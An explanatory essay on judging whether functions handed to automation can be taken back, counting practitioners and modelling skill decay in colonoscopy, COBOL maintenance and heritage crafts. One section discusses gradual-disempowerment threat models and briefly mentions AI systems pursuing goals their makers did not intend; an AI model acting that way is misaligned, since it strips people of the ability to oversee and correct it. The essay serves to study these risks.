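# Counting Practitioners and Measuring Skill Decay to Judge Whether a Function Can Still Be Taken Back

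## What it means to lose a function that has been handed over

Deskilling is the loss of human ability that follows when a machine takes over a task. The loss usually doesn't matter, as with the skill of cutting a quill pen. It matters when people still need the task done to some standard and might one day have to do it themselves, because the machine failed, became too expensive or lost their trust. Such a task is a *function*, such as flying an approach to a runway or keeping a payment system running. Once an automated system does most of the work, it is a *delegated function*. Whether people could take it back depends partly on how many can still do it and how well, and the evidence comes mainly from programmers of COBOL (a business language from around 1960), airline pilots and heritage crafts.

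A newer case comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor threads a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now flag adenomas on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in a study discussed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), followed experienced endoscopists at several centres that had brought such software into routine use. After its introduction, the doctors' detection rate when working without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The result is contested. The study was observational, so something else may have changed as well, and an earlier randomised trial by Ladabaum and colleagues (2023) had found that this class of software did not improve detection, which makes it harder to argue that the software helped doctors and they then came to depend on it. The doctor also still steers the camera, so colonoscopy is only partly delegated.

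Suppose, though, that a country's hospitals let the software do all the spotting for twenty years and then had to switch it off. The country would need enough doctors for its patients who could still find adenomas unaided at the old rate. That rate is the *performance standard*, the measurable level a person must reach, in a stated time, to count as able to do the task. If there were too few such doctors, others would have to learn or relearn the skill from someone able to teach it, before too many cancers went unnoticed.

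A *practitioner* is a person who can meet the standard without the automated system. A doctor who reaches 28% only with the software running is not a practitioner, even if they hold the job. A *lapsed practitioner* once met the standard but no longer does the task regularly.

### Rust, shortage and the last teacher

Rust, or *skill decay*, comes first. It is the loss of performance during a period in which a person does not use a skill. The *skill half-life* is the time without use after which half of the gain from training is lost. If the colonoscopy result is real, the endoscopists got rusty within about three months, even though they never stopped doing colonoscopies.

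Rust is also the easiest loss to repair. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, says the cure is in principle simply to bring back the practice that the machine displaced. A short course of this kind is called *refresher training*. The same work says rust is the easiest loss to notice, because people start to fail assessments they used to pass. But *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, describes the erosion as gradual and often imperceptible. Whether the loss is noticed depends largely on whether anyone runs the assessment. Nobody would have seen the drop in detection if the researchers had looked only at procedures with the software on.

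A shortage of practitioners is a separate problem that refresher training cannot fix, because the missing people never had the skill. Natali and colleagues call the cause "upskilling inhibition", in which trainees who always have the answer in front of them do not work through the hard cases on which earlier doctors learned. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the same concern about organisations in general, where machines take over the routine work that used to train juniors. Jobs can also disappear. A study by Kunst, cited in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), used wage and employment data from more than 160 countries to examine falling demand for skilled production workers, and in that case the lack of jobs drove the deskilling. Meanwhile, the people who learned the old way retire.

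Three measures describe a shortage. The *age profile* is the number of practitioners at each age, which is far more informative than their average age. *Training throughput* is the number of people a year who reach the standard for the first time, and *time to competence* is how long a newcomer needs to reach that standard. Recruitment slowly repairs a shortage, as long as somebody can still teach the recruits.

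*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) distinguishes between doctors no longer learning a skill that medical schools once taught and a whole profession losing it because no one remembers how to do the task. Teachers may outlast practitioners by some years, since a retired endoscopist with slow hands can perhaps still tell a trainee what to look for. Once the teachers are gone too, the skill has to be rediscovered from records, old equipment and trial and error. This is not hopeless, since whoever first learned to spot adenomas on a screen had no teacher either, but nobody can predict when it would succeed, and the recovered skill may differ from the original.

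The last teacher matters much more than the ones before. Suppose a country needs 200 endoscopists who can work unaided, each practitioner can train one person at a time, and training takes five years. Starting from 50 practitioners, the country would have 100 after five years and 200 after ten. Starting from five, it would need thirty years, and starting from one, forty, even if nobody retired in the meantime, which is unrealistic over such long periods. The *recovery time*, meaning how long it would take to have enough practitioners again starting from those who remain, grows as people leave and becomes infinite when the last one does, because nobody is left to train a replacement.

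### Slow to reverse, or irreversible

People who call skill loss "irreversible" usually mean something weaker, which engineers call *hysteresis*. A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history, so that removing the cause of a change does not simply undo it. The lost skill can be recovered, but recovering it takes longer than losing it did.

Delegation has this property because of a feedback that *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) spells out. Handing over a task reduces practice. With less practice, doing the task yourself becomes slower or worse, and so handing over the next one looks more attractive. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, put this into a small mathematical model. Let H be human capability, from 0 to 1, and D the share of the task that people delegate. Then

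$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

The first half of the equation describes learning, which happens at a rate α, only on the part of the task that people still do themselves (1 − D), and faster when they already have some skill to build on (H + ε). The second half describes forgetting, which happens at a rate β and increases with the share delegated (D). In a second equation, people delegate more whenever the machine's capability exceeds their own, and social pressure increases delegation further.

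If we ignore social pressure, a doctor with a capability of 0.9 has no reason to hand a task over to software with a capability of 0.85. If hospital policy makes her hand it over anyway and her capability falls to 0.3, the software is then far better than she is, even though it hasn't changed. Its capability would have to fall below 0.3 before it made sense for her to do the job herself again.

Whether this trap is permanent depends on ε, a small number for the capacity to relearn from almost nothing through education or training. If ε is zero, a capability of zero stays at zero, whatever happens to the machine. Park and colleagues set ε at 0.01, which makes recovery possible, and they put the time it takes at the order of 1/(αε), or 100/α. That estimate seems too pessimistic under their own equation, because it reflects the speed of learning at the very start, and learning speeds up as skill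 returns. If people stop delegating altogether, solving the equation gives about 6.7/α to climb from zero to 0.9, roughly three times the 2.2/α it takes from one half. In the model, people stay at low capability mostly because they have no reason to stop delegating.

Park and colleagues concede that each of the paper's four domain estimates of forgetting rests on a single observation, so the fitted numbers deserve little weight. The model's structure is still useful. The supply of teachers is the closest equivalent to ε in a real profession, and it determines whether a lost function is recovered slowly or never.

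*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines loss similarly for humanity as a whole. Permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the permanent absence of any realistic means to restore it, so dependence or temporary delegation does not qualify. That test is too strict to be very useful for a single function, because people who need cancer screening cannot wait forty years for it to be restored. The *point of no return* for a function is therefore the moment after which people cannot recover it within a time, or at a cost, that those who need it could accept. The same number of practitioners can mean that cancer screening is past that point while a craft that can wait a generation is still well short of it.

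### Gradual disempowerment, and the quarrel over skill

The best-known statement of the larger worry is *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI seizing power. In their account, firms, governments and audiences would gradually replace human workers, officials and artists with machines that compete better. Economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they needed people to run them, and each replacement reduces that need. Changes in one domain would reinforce changes in the others until the loss of human influence became "effectively irreversible".

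That argument does not depend on people losing their skills, because a country full of competent endoscopists and civil servants would also lose influence if no institution had any use for them.

Later writers give skill a more central role. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes a causal chain in which institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and hand more decisions to AI, human capacity withers, people can no longer contest the decisions, and the arrangement becomes permanent. He argues that below some threshold of capacity, rebuilding expertise has to compete for money with highly optimised AI systems, and a rational institution will not fund it. In his simulations, capacity decays to the point of irreversibility in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. These figures come only from the simulations,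 not from any institution's record. Because the obstacle he describes is cost, a government willing to pay could still rebuild expertise if it could find teachers. *When Autonomy Breaks* also treats deskilling as part of an existential risk, and Natali and colleagues borrow the psychologist Gary Klein's idea of a "second singularity", the point at which repeated delegation has permanently destroyed professional know-how.

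Others doubt that skill loss matters this much, or that it happens at all. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, which also warns of deskilling, raises the objection that AI will presumably grow more reliable, so it will matter less if doctors lack the skills of earlier generations. This is a fair point about breakdowns, but it is weaker where people want a function back for another reason, such as disliking what the system is used for. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) lists the ability to leave a workflow and rebuild a practice among the capacities people should keep, because some dependencies become harmful as alternatives slowly disappear, without any dramatic failure. People who have lost a skill may no longer be able to judge whether the machine is as reliable as its makers claim, a danger that *Intelligent AI Delegation* also raises.

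*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, criticizes the wider argument. It argues that the convincing versions either rely on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) or end with a few humans holding power over the rest. If so, the number of endoscopists who can work unaided is a side issue, and the main question is who or what controls the machines.

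Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, organise and resist, so the path may branch or turn back. This seems right as sociology, but the objection is strongest for functions that still have practitioners. If a movement wins a ban on automated cancer screening, it still needs doctors to do the screening.

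The evidence does not settle whether AI causes deskilling. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites one contested field study, the precedent of aviation and some small or correlational findings as evidence that it does, and a large body of contrary results from earlier technologies. Natali and colleagues also find that conclusive evidence is limited. But we can judge whether a particular function is recoverable without settling the larger question about civilisation, because we can count the people who perform that function whichever side is right.

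### The criterion

A function is past recovery when the remaining practitioners and teachers, with the skills they still have, cannot restore the needed workforce in a tolerable time.

The criterion counts people because counting machines or documents would be misleading. Switching off an automated system does not bring back the ability it displaced. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for what remains in organisations that had expected the old abilities to return by themselves: too few skilled staff, lost tacit knowledge (the know-how that people have but cannot fully write down) and less confidence in human judgement. Equipment matters too, but a hospital can buy endoscopes faster than it can train someone to read the picture. A manual can last a century and may help people rediscover a lost skill sooner, but nobody can tell from it whether a reader could reach a detection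 rate of 28%. Practitioners have known ages and retirement dates, and they can take a test every year.

There may also be too few skilled people simply because the volume of work has grown since the handover, so passing this test does not prove that people can resume the function.

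## Defining the task, counting who can do it, and reading their ages

The first step of a headcount is to describe the function and its performance standard, because "people who know COBOL" can't be counted until it is clear what they need to know it for. A bank, for instance, needs someone who can change the program that calculates interest when a tax rule changes, have the new version running before the rule takes effect, and leave every customer's balance correct.

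The description should include how much work there is, which may be less than it looks. Hypercubic, which sells AI tools for mainframes (the large computers that run most COBOL programs), reports that an internal audit at the US Office of Personnel Management found about 20% of 1,780 COBOL programs unused. Nobody needs to be able to change those programs, but someone who can read them has to confirm that they are unused.

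The second step is to decide who counts. Retired people, people who have moved to other work, contractors and people abroad may all be able to help. A sensible rule is to include anyone who could be doing the work, to the standard, within the time the organisation can wait. Retirees often qualify for a while. Saginaw County in Michigan ran everything from payroll to the prosecutor's office on 4 million lines of COBOL. *Brain drain*, an IT World Canada article built around a survey by the magazine Computerworld, reports that the county lost its systems programmers, failed for two years to fill a COBOL post, and ended up contracting with its own retired employees. That works only while the retirees want to work, so they belong in a separate column with their ages. A separate test is needed to find out whether they can still do the job.

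Contractors are easy to count twice. Dickens (2024), in *Are Enterprises Ignoring Mainframe Skills in Their Modernization Push?*, cites a survey by the IT services company Kyndryl in which 77% of organisations relied on outside providers to fill skills gaps. If ten banks use the same fifty contractors, each bank can truthfully report fifty, and a survey that adds up the answers will count 500, even though all ten banks would call the same fifty people in an emergency. Whether to count programmers abroad depends on whether they would still be available in the situation being planned for. A bank planning for ordinary retirements can include them, but a government planning for a break in relations with the country where they live can't.

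The third step is to choose a source. National occupational statistics cover everybody but usually group different skills together. Hypercubic notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts COBOL programmers in one category with programmers of every other language. Licensing records are better where they exist, as for pilots, because the issuing authority knows the holders' ages. Some crafts have registers. COBOL programmers have neither licences nor a register, so almost everything written about them as a workforce comes from employer surveys. For a single organisation, the best source is its own payroll, with birth dates, plus a list of who can change which system.

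The last step, which people usually skip, is to estimate the error. In the *International Cobol Survey Report* (2015) from Micro Focus, which sells COBOL software, 43.4% of respondents had one to five developers supporting COBOL, 15.8% had five to 20, 7.2% had 20 to 50, 16.1% had more than 50, and 17.4% had none in-house. If 1,000 firms followed this distribution, those with up to 50 developers would have about 5,800 between them, taking the middle of each band. The 161 firms with more than 50 would add about 16,000 if they averaged 100 developers each, and about 80,000 if they averaged 500. The total would therefore be between about 22,000 and 86,000, depending on the average for the largest firms, which the survey's bands don't provide. Nearly a quarter of the respondents also worked at firms with fewer than ten employees, so the sample may not look much like the banks and government agencies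 that people worry about.

### How the definition changes the answer

When *Brain drain* appeared, Bank of New York Mellon had 112,500 COBOL programs, totalling 343 million lines, and "a few hundred" COBOL programmers. If that means 300, each looked after more than a million lines on average.

If having used COBOL at some point is enough, the number of people who could have replaced them is probably huge. It would include accountants who took a course in 1975, and nobody has counted these people. Micro Focus's narrower estimate is that 2 million people actively work with COBOL, but Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018) adds that probably only a small proportion of them write or change code.

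If the standard is writing a correct COBOL program, there is hardly a shortage, because other programmers can learn the language quickly. David Brown, who ran the bank's IT transformation group, said he could move Java programmers to COBOL, and the consultancy Accenture said it could train new COBOL programmers quickly. TechChannel's *Closing the COBOL Programming Skills Gap* promotes a 12-week course.

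Becoming useful on a mainframe takes longer. One decision-maker interviewed for Forrester (2020), a study Deloitte commissioned, said new staff needed at least one to two years to get up to speed. IBM has told customers that learning on the job can take three to five years.

The strictest definition, and the one that matters to the bank, counts only people who can change this bank's system safely. Brown estimated that learning to do so takes a year or more, with experienced colleagues there to teach. His main worry was the business logic, the rules about accounts and payments that programmers had built into the code over decades and that no textbook contains. David Garza, whose firm Trinity Millennium Group converts old systems, said that some systems were so tangled that their owners did not let programmers change them. By the strict definition, such a system has no practitioners, even though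 it runs every night without trouble.

Forrester's *Mainframe Application Development Maturity Model* (2026) supports the view that understanding the system is the slow part. Its survey, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026, covered 390 people who make decisions about software development at large companies. Of these, 63% said that just identifying where to make a code change took five weeks or longer. 80% said the same of getting a developer who was new to mainframes started, but this figure is less informative than it looks because "five weeks or more" was the top answer, so it doesn't distinguish six weeks from five years. Broadcom, which sells mainframe software, paid for the study.

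The choice of definition also explains some of the disagreement over whether a shortage exists. Dickens reports a 65% increase in mainframe-trained professionals, based on research that his firm, Futurum, did with IBM, Broadcom and another vendor. That increase can be real even if Brown's bank gets no new people who understand its programs.

### Where the COBOL numbers come from

Articles about COBOL often repeat four figures: an average programmer age of 58, 10% of programmers retiring every year, 84,000 posts unfilled by 2020, and 2 million people working with the language. The last two have something like a method behind them, but the methods don't support what people now use the figures for. The first two have no visible method.

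The 2 million figure may date from 1997. In Slashdot's *Are We Overestimating the Number of COBOL Transactions Each Day?* (2021), an anonymous reader says that the research firm DataPro surveyed 421 companies that year, all of them mainframe owners, and scaled the results up to the whole world. Gartner, a larger research firm, bought DataPro in the same year, and later writers credited the numbers to Gartner. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but it is consistent with later figures. The blog post *how widely used is cobol* (2009) quotes a Gartner estimate of about two million COBOL programmers for 2002, and Micro Focus was still giving 2 million in 2018. Another blog post, *let hear it for cobol* (2008), credits Gartner with an estimate of about 90,000, less than a twentieth as many. Either the two estimates use very different definitions or at least one is badly wrong.

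The number also conflicts with the others on the list. If 10% of COBOL programmers had retired every year from 2002 without replacement, the total would have fallen from 2 million to about 370,000 by 2018. Keeping it at 2 million would have required some 200,000 new COBOL programmers a year, and nobody claims there were that many.

The 84,000 started as a forecast by IBM. IBM's *Mainframe Skills* (2014), a slide deck meant to reassure customers who feared a shortage, projected 80,000 additional mainframe positions worldwide by 2020. A higher-numbered version of the same slides, also titled IBM's *Mainframe Skills* (2014), gives 37,200, which IBM projected from the growth in mainframe computing capacity between 2005 and 2013. It adds that retirements would increase demand but doesn't say by how much. Saxena's *Mainframe Technology* (2016) cites an IBM handbook that forecast about 37,000 new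 mainframe administration positions, or 84,000 including retirements. So the 84,000 was probably a forecast of all job openings, more than half of them from retirement, and the jobs were for administrators, who keep the machines running, rather than for people who write COBOL.

The claim became more alarming with each retelling. Data Centre Solutions' *Legacy skills have become a ticking time bomb* first refers to 84,000 new positions, then two sentences later to 84,000 vacancies. TechChannel reports 84,000 unfilled mainframe positions by 2020. *The COBOL Cliff Is Not a Talent Problem* (Deaton, 2026) describes 84,000 unfilled positions for COBOL programmers. Hypercubic presents the number as an estimate of jobs that were unfilled in 2020, crediting a December 2024 report by ACT-IAC, a government and IT industry group. An opening that is filled the next month is not a shortage, and none of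 these writers gives a count of jobs that stayed empty.

In an earlier forecast, SHARE, an association of IBM mainframe users, expected 20,000 mainframe jobs to open up as the generation of the 1960s retired, Network Computing reported. According to IBM's slides, 25,000 mainframe jobs were filled between 2005 and 2013.

The average age of 58 and the 10% retirement rate are cited together. Fujitsu's *What's the future for COBOL?* (2020) credits them to IBM. Deaton and Hypercubic credit them to Phil Teplitzky in 2019, and Deaton calls his work a demographic study. Their source appears to be a TechChannel article that states both numbers in one sentence, cites no survey or other source, and goes on to promote its 12-week course. The numbers may still be roughly right, but other figures suggest a younger workforce. Red Hat's podcast *The COBOL Chronicles* found no agreed number, though most of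 the experts its makers asked put the average at 53. BMC's *Shedding light on the mainframe skills gap*, from another software vendor, reports a survey in which 53% of mainframe professionals were under 50. If the average in that group were 58, the remaining 47% would have to average at least 67. Mainframe professionals are a wider group than COBOL programmers, so the survey doesn't refute the average of 58, but the gap is large.

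The 10% may come from a survey of 520 chief information officers commissioned by the software company Compuware. heise online's *Mehr Kosten durch fehlende Mainframe-Expertise* (2011) reports that, according to the survey, 40% of mainframe programmers would retire within five years. Losing 10% a year for five years comes to 41%. A 2018 paper by the outsourcing company Ensono forecast that nearly 20% of the mainframe workforce would retire over five years, which is about 4.4% a year. Both figures are employers' expectations, and retirements are easily delayed. *Brain drain* quotes a Compuware manager saying that the weak economy had given everyone "a hall pass" because fewer people were retiring.

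National statistics provide a rough check. Hypercubic assumes 100,000 dedicated COBOL specialists in the United States and applies the 10% rate, which gives 10,000 retirements a year. It concludes that replacements will fall short because the government projects only about 5,500 openings a year for computer programmers in every language. But almost all of those openings come from people leaving, so the figures would mean that more COBOL programmers retire each year than programmers of all kinds leave the occupation. There must be fewer specialists than Hypercubic assumes, or they retire more slowly, or many of them work under another job title.

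### The Computerworld survey and its successors

The survey behind *Brain drain* is better than any of this, because readers can see who answered and what they said. Computerworld asked 357 IT professionals, and 46% had already noticed a shortage of COBOL programmers. Half said their COBOL staff had an average age of 45 or older, and 22% said the average was 55 or older. COBOL was still in use at 64% of the respondents' organisations.

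The 22% is a share of respondents, not programmers. A county with three COBOL programmers counts the same as a bank with three hundred, so the figure can't be used to work out how many programmers are over 55. It is also hard to reconcile with a worldwide average age of 58. Both could be right only if the minority of organisations with older staff employed most of the programmers, or if programmers had aged a great deal since the survey. Reports of a shortage are impressions that depend partly on what the employer pays, and Saginaw County had not raised its pay for eight years.

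Sources also disagree about the survey's date. It seems to be from 2012, when Bank of New York Mellon gave Computerworld its figures, but Fujitsu dates it to 2014, and Cobsolete, a site that urges companies to abandon COBOL, dates it to 2009. The mistake matters for Cobsolete because it uses the survey as the starting point of a projection. It assumes 2 million COBOL developers in 2009, with 5% retiring and 15,000 joining each year, and predicts about 400,000 by 2030. If the 5% is correctly taken each year from those who remain, the same assumptions give nearly 900,000. That is still a big fall, but it is about twice Cobsolete's prediction, even if the inputs are right.

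There is less recent evidence than the number of articles suggests. Hypercubic cites two sources. In a late-2025 survey by BizTech Magazine, 71% of mainframe teams were understaffed and 54% were underfunded. A February 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, found that at least ten federal agencies had persistent difficulty recruiting people with COBOL skills. According to Increment, the Office of Personnel Management said in 2014 that it expected costs to rise by 10% to 15% a year as people with the necessary skills retired. These statements by employers about hiring and money make a real problem likely in government, but they include no headcounts or ages.

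Deaton's article, from May 2026, still gives the average age as "now 58".

### New Jersey's appeal for volunteers

In April 2020, New Jersey's unemployment system struggled with the flood of claims from people the pandemic had put out of work. AARP, the American association for older people, reported that Governor Phil Murphy appealed for health workers and also for people with COBOL skills, whom the state needed because its computer systems were old. Kansas and Connecticut also cited old technology as a reason for delays. The episode became the standard evidence that the world was running out of COBOL programmers.

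The historian Mar Hicks disputed this in *Built to Last*, an essay from the same year. Hicks argued that the COBOL programs processing the claims had held up, and that the trouble was in the newer Java website where people applied. In Hicks's account, states had spent years cutting the staff who maintained their systems, then blamed the language when the systems came under strain. TechRadar's *We're all at the mercy of this decades-old programming language* makes the milder point that a skills gap is only part of the COBOL problem.

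If Hicks is right, New Jersey was short of paid posts rather than people able to fill them. A state that has cut its maintenance team from ten people to two will look short of COBOL programmers however many there are in the country. It can fix a shortage of posts by hiring, which is faster than the training needed to fix a shortage of people. But people who lose maintenance jobs find other work, let their skills lapse and retire, so a cut that lasts long enough turns into a real loss of practitioners.

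Volunteers would have been of limited use in any case, because few people outside New Jersey could have known how its system worked. O'Reilly's *On COBOL* observes that calls for COBOL programmers recur roughly every five years, and that people muddle through and then forget about the problem. That is some evidence that employers can find people when they are desperate enough to pay, but little evidence of how long they can keep doing so.

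### What AI translation does to the count

Companies now hope that AI tools will solve the problem by explaining old code to newcomers or translating it into a modern language. In the 2026 Forrester survey, 64% of respondents expected AI tools to ease their gaps in skills and expertise. Stowell, an IBM vice president, writes in *How AI and a community come together to boost mainframe skills* that AI agents are already helping to make up for the loss of retiring experts. This is still mostly expectation, since even among the most advanced organisations in the Forrester survey, only 24% named AI tools among those their mainframe developers used most.

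Suppose a bank converts its entire COBOL system into Java that passes every test. The bank no longer needs people who can write COBOL, and a count of people who know the system's language will rise sharply, because Java programmers are plentiful. But the new code contains the same business rules as the old, and nobody had to understand those rules to translate them. If the bank then lets its COBOL programmers go, the number of people who can safely change the system may fall to zero just as the shortage appears to end.

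Rebuilding that understanding can be expensive. One of Trinity Millennium's clients spent $1 million on having outsiders analyse its COBOL programs and reconstruct the business logic. Garza said the work would have cost $200,000 and taken a tenth of the time if the original programmers had still been there. He sells this service, so the comparison is not neutral, but asking the programmers is plausibly cheaper than working out the logic from the code. Deaton suggests using AI tools to help question the remaining experts before they leave, which seems sensible whoever does it.

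AI tools could also increase the number of practitioners. If finding where to make a change takes five weeks, a tool that explains the code could make newcomers competent much sooner, provided that they learn the system as they use it. Forrester advises companies to use AI to understand old code, not to rely on AI-generated code, and to make developers responsible for whatever they ship. People who can change the system only with the AI tool are not practitioners, but the organisation should list them separately because they may be adequate while the tool is available.

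### Why an average age misleads

After listing the practitioners, the next step is to find out when they will leave, which their average age can't show. Suppose three professions each have 100 people, everyone retires at 65, and nobody new joins.

| Profession | Aged 30 | Aged 40 | Aged 50 | Aged 60 | Average age | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 45 | 75 | 50 |
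| Mostly mid-career | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 45 | 100 | 50 |
| Young and old only | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 50 |

Each profession has an average age of 45, yet after ten years one has lost nobody and another has lost half its people. The profession made up of the young and the old is also in more trouble than a headcount would show, because the people leaving are the ones who would have taught the others. Mainframe work may now have this age pattern. Dickens (2024), in *2024 Global Mainframe Skills Report*, disputes that the workforce is simply ageing, and describes early-career entrants alongside a shortage of mid-career people.

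A steady average age is no more reassuring, though it could mean steady replacement. If a profession has equal numbers at every age from 49 to 67, and a 49-year-old switching from other work replaces each person who retires at 67, the average stays at 58 and the profession stays the same size.

But a profession that recruits nobody can have the same constant average age. Suppose again that people retire at 67, and that each age group is 10% smaller than the group one year older. Then 10% of the profession is 67, and the average age is 58. When the 67-year-olds leave, everyone else is a year older, so the proportions and the average stay the same. After ten years only 35% of the people remain, and their average age is still 58. An average age of 58 and 10% retiring each year are also the two famous COBOL numbers, so those figures are at least consistent with each other, and they would describe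 a profession that is disappearing.

The average may also look steady because people have been copying an old figure. If the COBOL average was 58 in 2019 and the same people were still working in 2026, it would have risen to 65. For it to be 58 again, retirements and recruits must have offset seven years of ageing almost exactly. That is possible, but Deaton offers no new measurement, only the 2019 figure and unnamed "industry tracking" that he says shows the average creeping higher.

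To project retirements you need the number of people at each age and the share who leave at each age. Write N for the number of practitioners of age a in year t, q for the share of people of that age who leave within the year, and E for newcomers who reach the performance standard. Then

$$N_{a+1,\,t+1} = N_{a,t}\,(1-q_a) + E_{a+1,\,t+1}$$

In words, next year's 61-year-olds are this year's 60-year-olds who stay, plus any newcomers of that age. Starting with E at zero is best because it shows what happens if training stops.

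Five-year age bands are good enough for a small group. For example, an imaginary bank has 40 people who can safely change the core system: 12 aged 60 to 64, ten aged 55 to 59, eight aged 50 to 54, and ten aged 45 to 49. If its records show that over five years it usually loses 80% of the oldest band, 30% of those aged 55 to 59, and 10% of the rest, it should expect to lose about 14 people and have 26 left. Those who remain then move up a band. If the same rates apply and everyone aged 65 or over leaves in the second five years, about 15 people will be left after ten years.

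The leaving rates are the weakest part of the projection, because they depend on pensions, pay and the economy. If only half of the oldest band left, the bank would have 29 people after the first five years. If all of the oldest band, half of those aged 55 to 59 and 10% of the rest left, it would have 21. A report should give that range. A later section works out the threshold for whether 21 people are enough, but an organisation that can't cope with 21 already knows it has a problem.

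### Which departures matter most

Even an accurate projection wrongly treats the 14 leavers as interchangeable. Deaton, whose firm sells modernisation work, illustrates this with two imaginary banks that each have 30 engineers and 50 critical applications. At the first, every engineer can work on every application. At the second, one or two engineers have looked after each application for 15 years. If two engineers retire, the first bank works more slowly for a time, while the second loses the ability to change some of its applications. Deaton puts the number lost at roughly seven. That is too high on his own figures, since two retirements would remove three or four on average even if every application had only one engineer, but his point still holds. He proposes measuring the share of critical systems that no more than two people understand, and says his firm's audits commonly find that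 25% to 50% of systems depend on five people or fewer.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, developed a method of ranking individual posts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends to nuclear operators in its guidance on knowledge loss. Each post gets two ratings from 1 to 5. The first is for how soon the holder is likely to leave, from 1 for about six years away or more to 5 for this year or next. The second is for how hard the holder would be to replace. A 1 means common skills that the employer can easily hire, and a 5 means critical knowledge that nobody has written down, no replacement available and several years of training. Multiplying the two gives a score of up to 25, and a post that scores 20 or more needs immediate action.

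Suppose the programmer who maintains the bank's interest calculation plans to retire next spring. Because she will leave in less than a year, the post gets a 5 for timing. A colleague understands part of the program and some documentation exists, but a replacement would still need about three years to learn the rest, so the post gets a 4 for difficulty. Multiplying the two gives 20, which means the bank should assign someone to work beside her now, although it is already late because that person will have less than a year to learn from her.

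The example shows that the score can understate how soon training must begin. Six years before she retired, the same programmer would have scored 1 × 4 = 4, near the bottom of the list. Three years before, when her successor needed to start, her score would still have been middling. Multiplying the ratings also gives the same score of 10 to a post that is easy to fill but vacant next year and to one that is very hard to fill but vacant in four or five years, although the first needs a job advertisement and the second needs an apprentice straight away. A manager can fix this by subtracting the time to competence from the time until retirement. When the result approaches zero, training has to begin, whatever the score.

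## Measuring whether enough new people are being trained

A bank that expects to lose 14 of its 40 core-system programmers in five years needs to know how many new ones will be ready by then. It can't work this out from the number of people on its training courses, because some will drop out, some will take other jobs, and the rest may need years of practice before the bank would let them change the live system.

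Six numbers together are a better measure. *Entrants* are the people who start training in a year, and *completions* are those who finish a course or apprenticeship. *Training throughput*, the number who reach the performance standard, is usually smaller than both because some people who finish still fall short. Time to competence determines how early a profession has to start recruiting. The number of trainees per teacher limits how many can learn at once, and the share who stay determines how many years of work the profession gets, on average, from each person it trains.

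Imagine a trade that needs 600 practitioners and has this intake every year:

| Stage | People a year |
|---|---|
| Start a one-year course | 200 |
| Finish the course | 120 |
| Find a job beside an experienced practitioner | 60 |
| Reach the performance standard after four years in the job | 36 |
| Are still in the trade two years later | 24 |

In the long run, the number of practitioners equals the number who arrive each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. Suppose the 24 who settle work for 20 years each and the 12 who leave early work for about one. The trade would end up with 24 × 20 + 12 × 1 = 492 practitioners, about a fifth fewer than it needs. Its college could still accurately report 200 enrolments a year, far more than the 30 or so lasting recruits the trade needs.

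The table also shows that doubling enrolments would add no practitioners if employers offer only 60 training jobs, so extra money spent on recruiting students would be wasted. An organisation that has only the enrolment figure would probably spend it on advertising the course anyway. Persuading all 36 people who reach the standard to stay would raise the long-run number of practitioners to 720.

The number of available teachers also limits how many people can be trained. If 60 people start training jobs each year, 36 finish four years later, and the rest drop out at an even rate, about 190 people are learning on the job at any moment. If a practitioner can teach only one person at a time, nearly two in five of the 492 have to be teaching. If only one in ten is willing to teach, the trade cannot keep up this intake, however many people want to join.

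It is easy to underestimate time to competence by averaging only the times of people who succeeded. Suppose ten people start together. Four reach the standard after two years, two more after four years, and the other four never do. The average for the six who succeeded is about two years and eight months, but it took four years for half the original group to qualify. The four-year figure is the one to use in planning. The estimate also depends on the standard of competence used. For mainframe work, estimates range from a 12-week course to five years on the job.

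Because training takes years, the number of practitioners responds late to changes in intake. In the imaginary trade, if a college doubled its places or closed today, the effect on the number of practitioners would not appear for five years.

### The Red List of Endangered Crafts

Every few years, Heritage Crafts, formerly the Heritage Crafts Association, assesses whether nearly 300 skills in the UK will reach the next generation and publishes the results in the Red List of Endangered Crafts. Bertram (2017) prepared the first edition, *The Radcliffe Red List of Endangered Crafts*, on a grant of £7,650. It covered crafts that rely on manual skill and an understanding of traditional materials and techniques, and that people have practised for at least two generations.

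Bertram borrowed the idea of risk categories from lists of threatened species and rare farm breeds. A craft is viable if there are enough craftspeople to pass its skills on to the next generation. "Currently viable" crafts meet this test and are in good health. "Endangered" crafts also meet it, but their practitioners are ageing or dwindling, or their market is shrinking. "Critically endangered" crafts are at serious risk of dying out, for instance because there is no way to pass them on. "Extinct" crafts died out within the past generation. Bertram put eight crafts, including swordsmithing and corn dolly making, in a fifth group, "data deficient", because there was too little information to place them.

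Practitioners of an endangered craft can still train their successors, so the viability test separates endangered crafts from critically endangered ones. The distinction between endangered and viable is mostly a judgement about which way the craft is heading.

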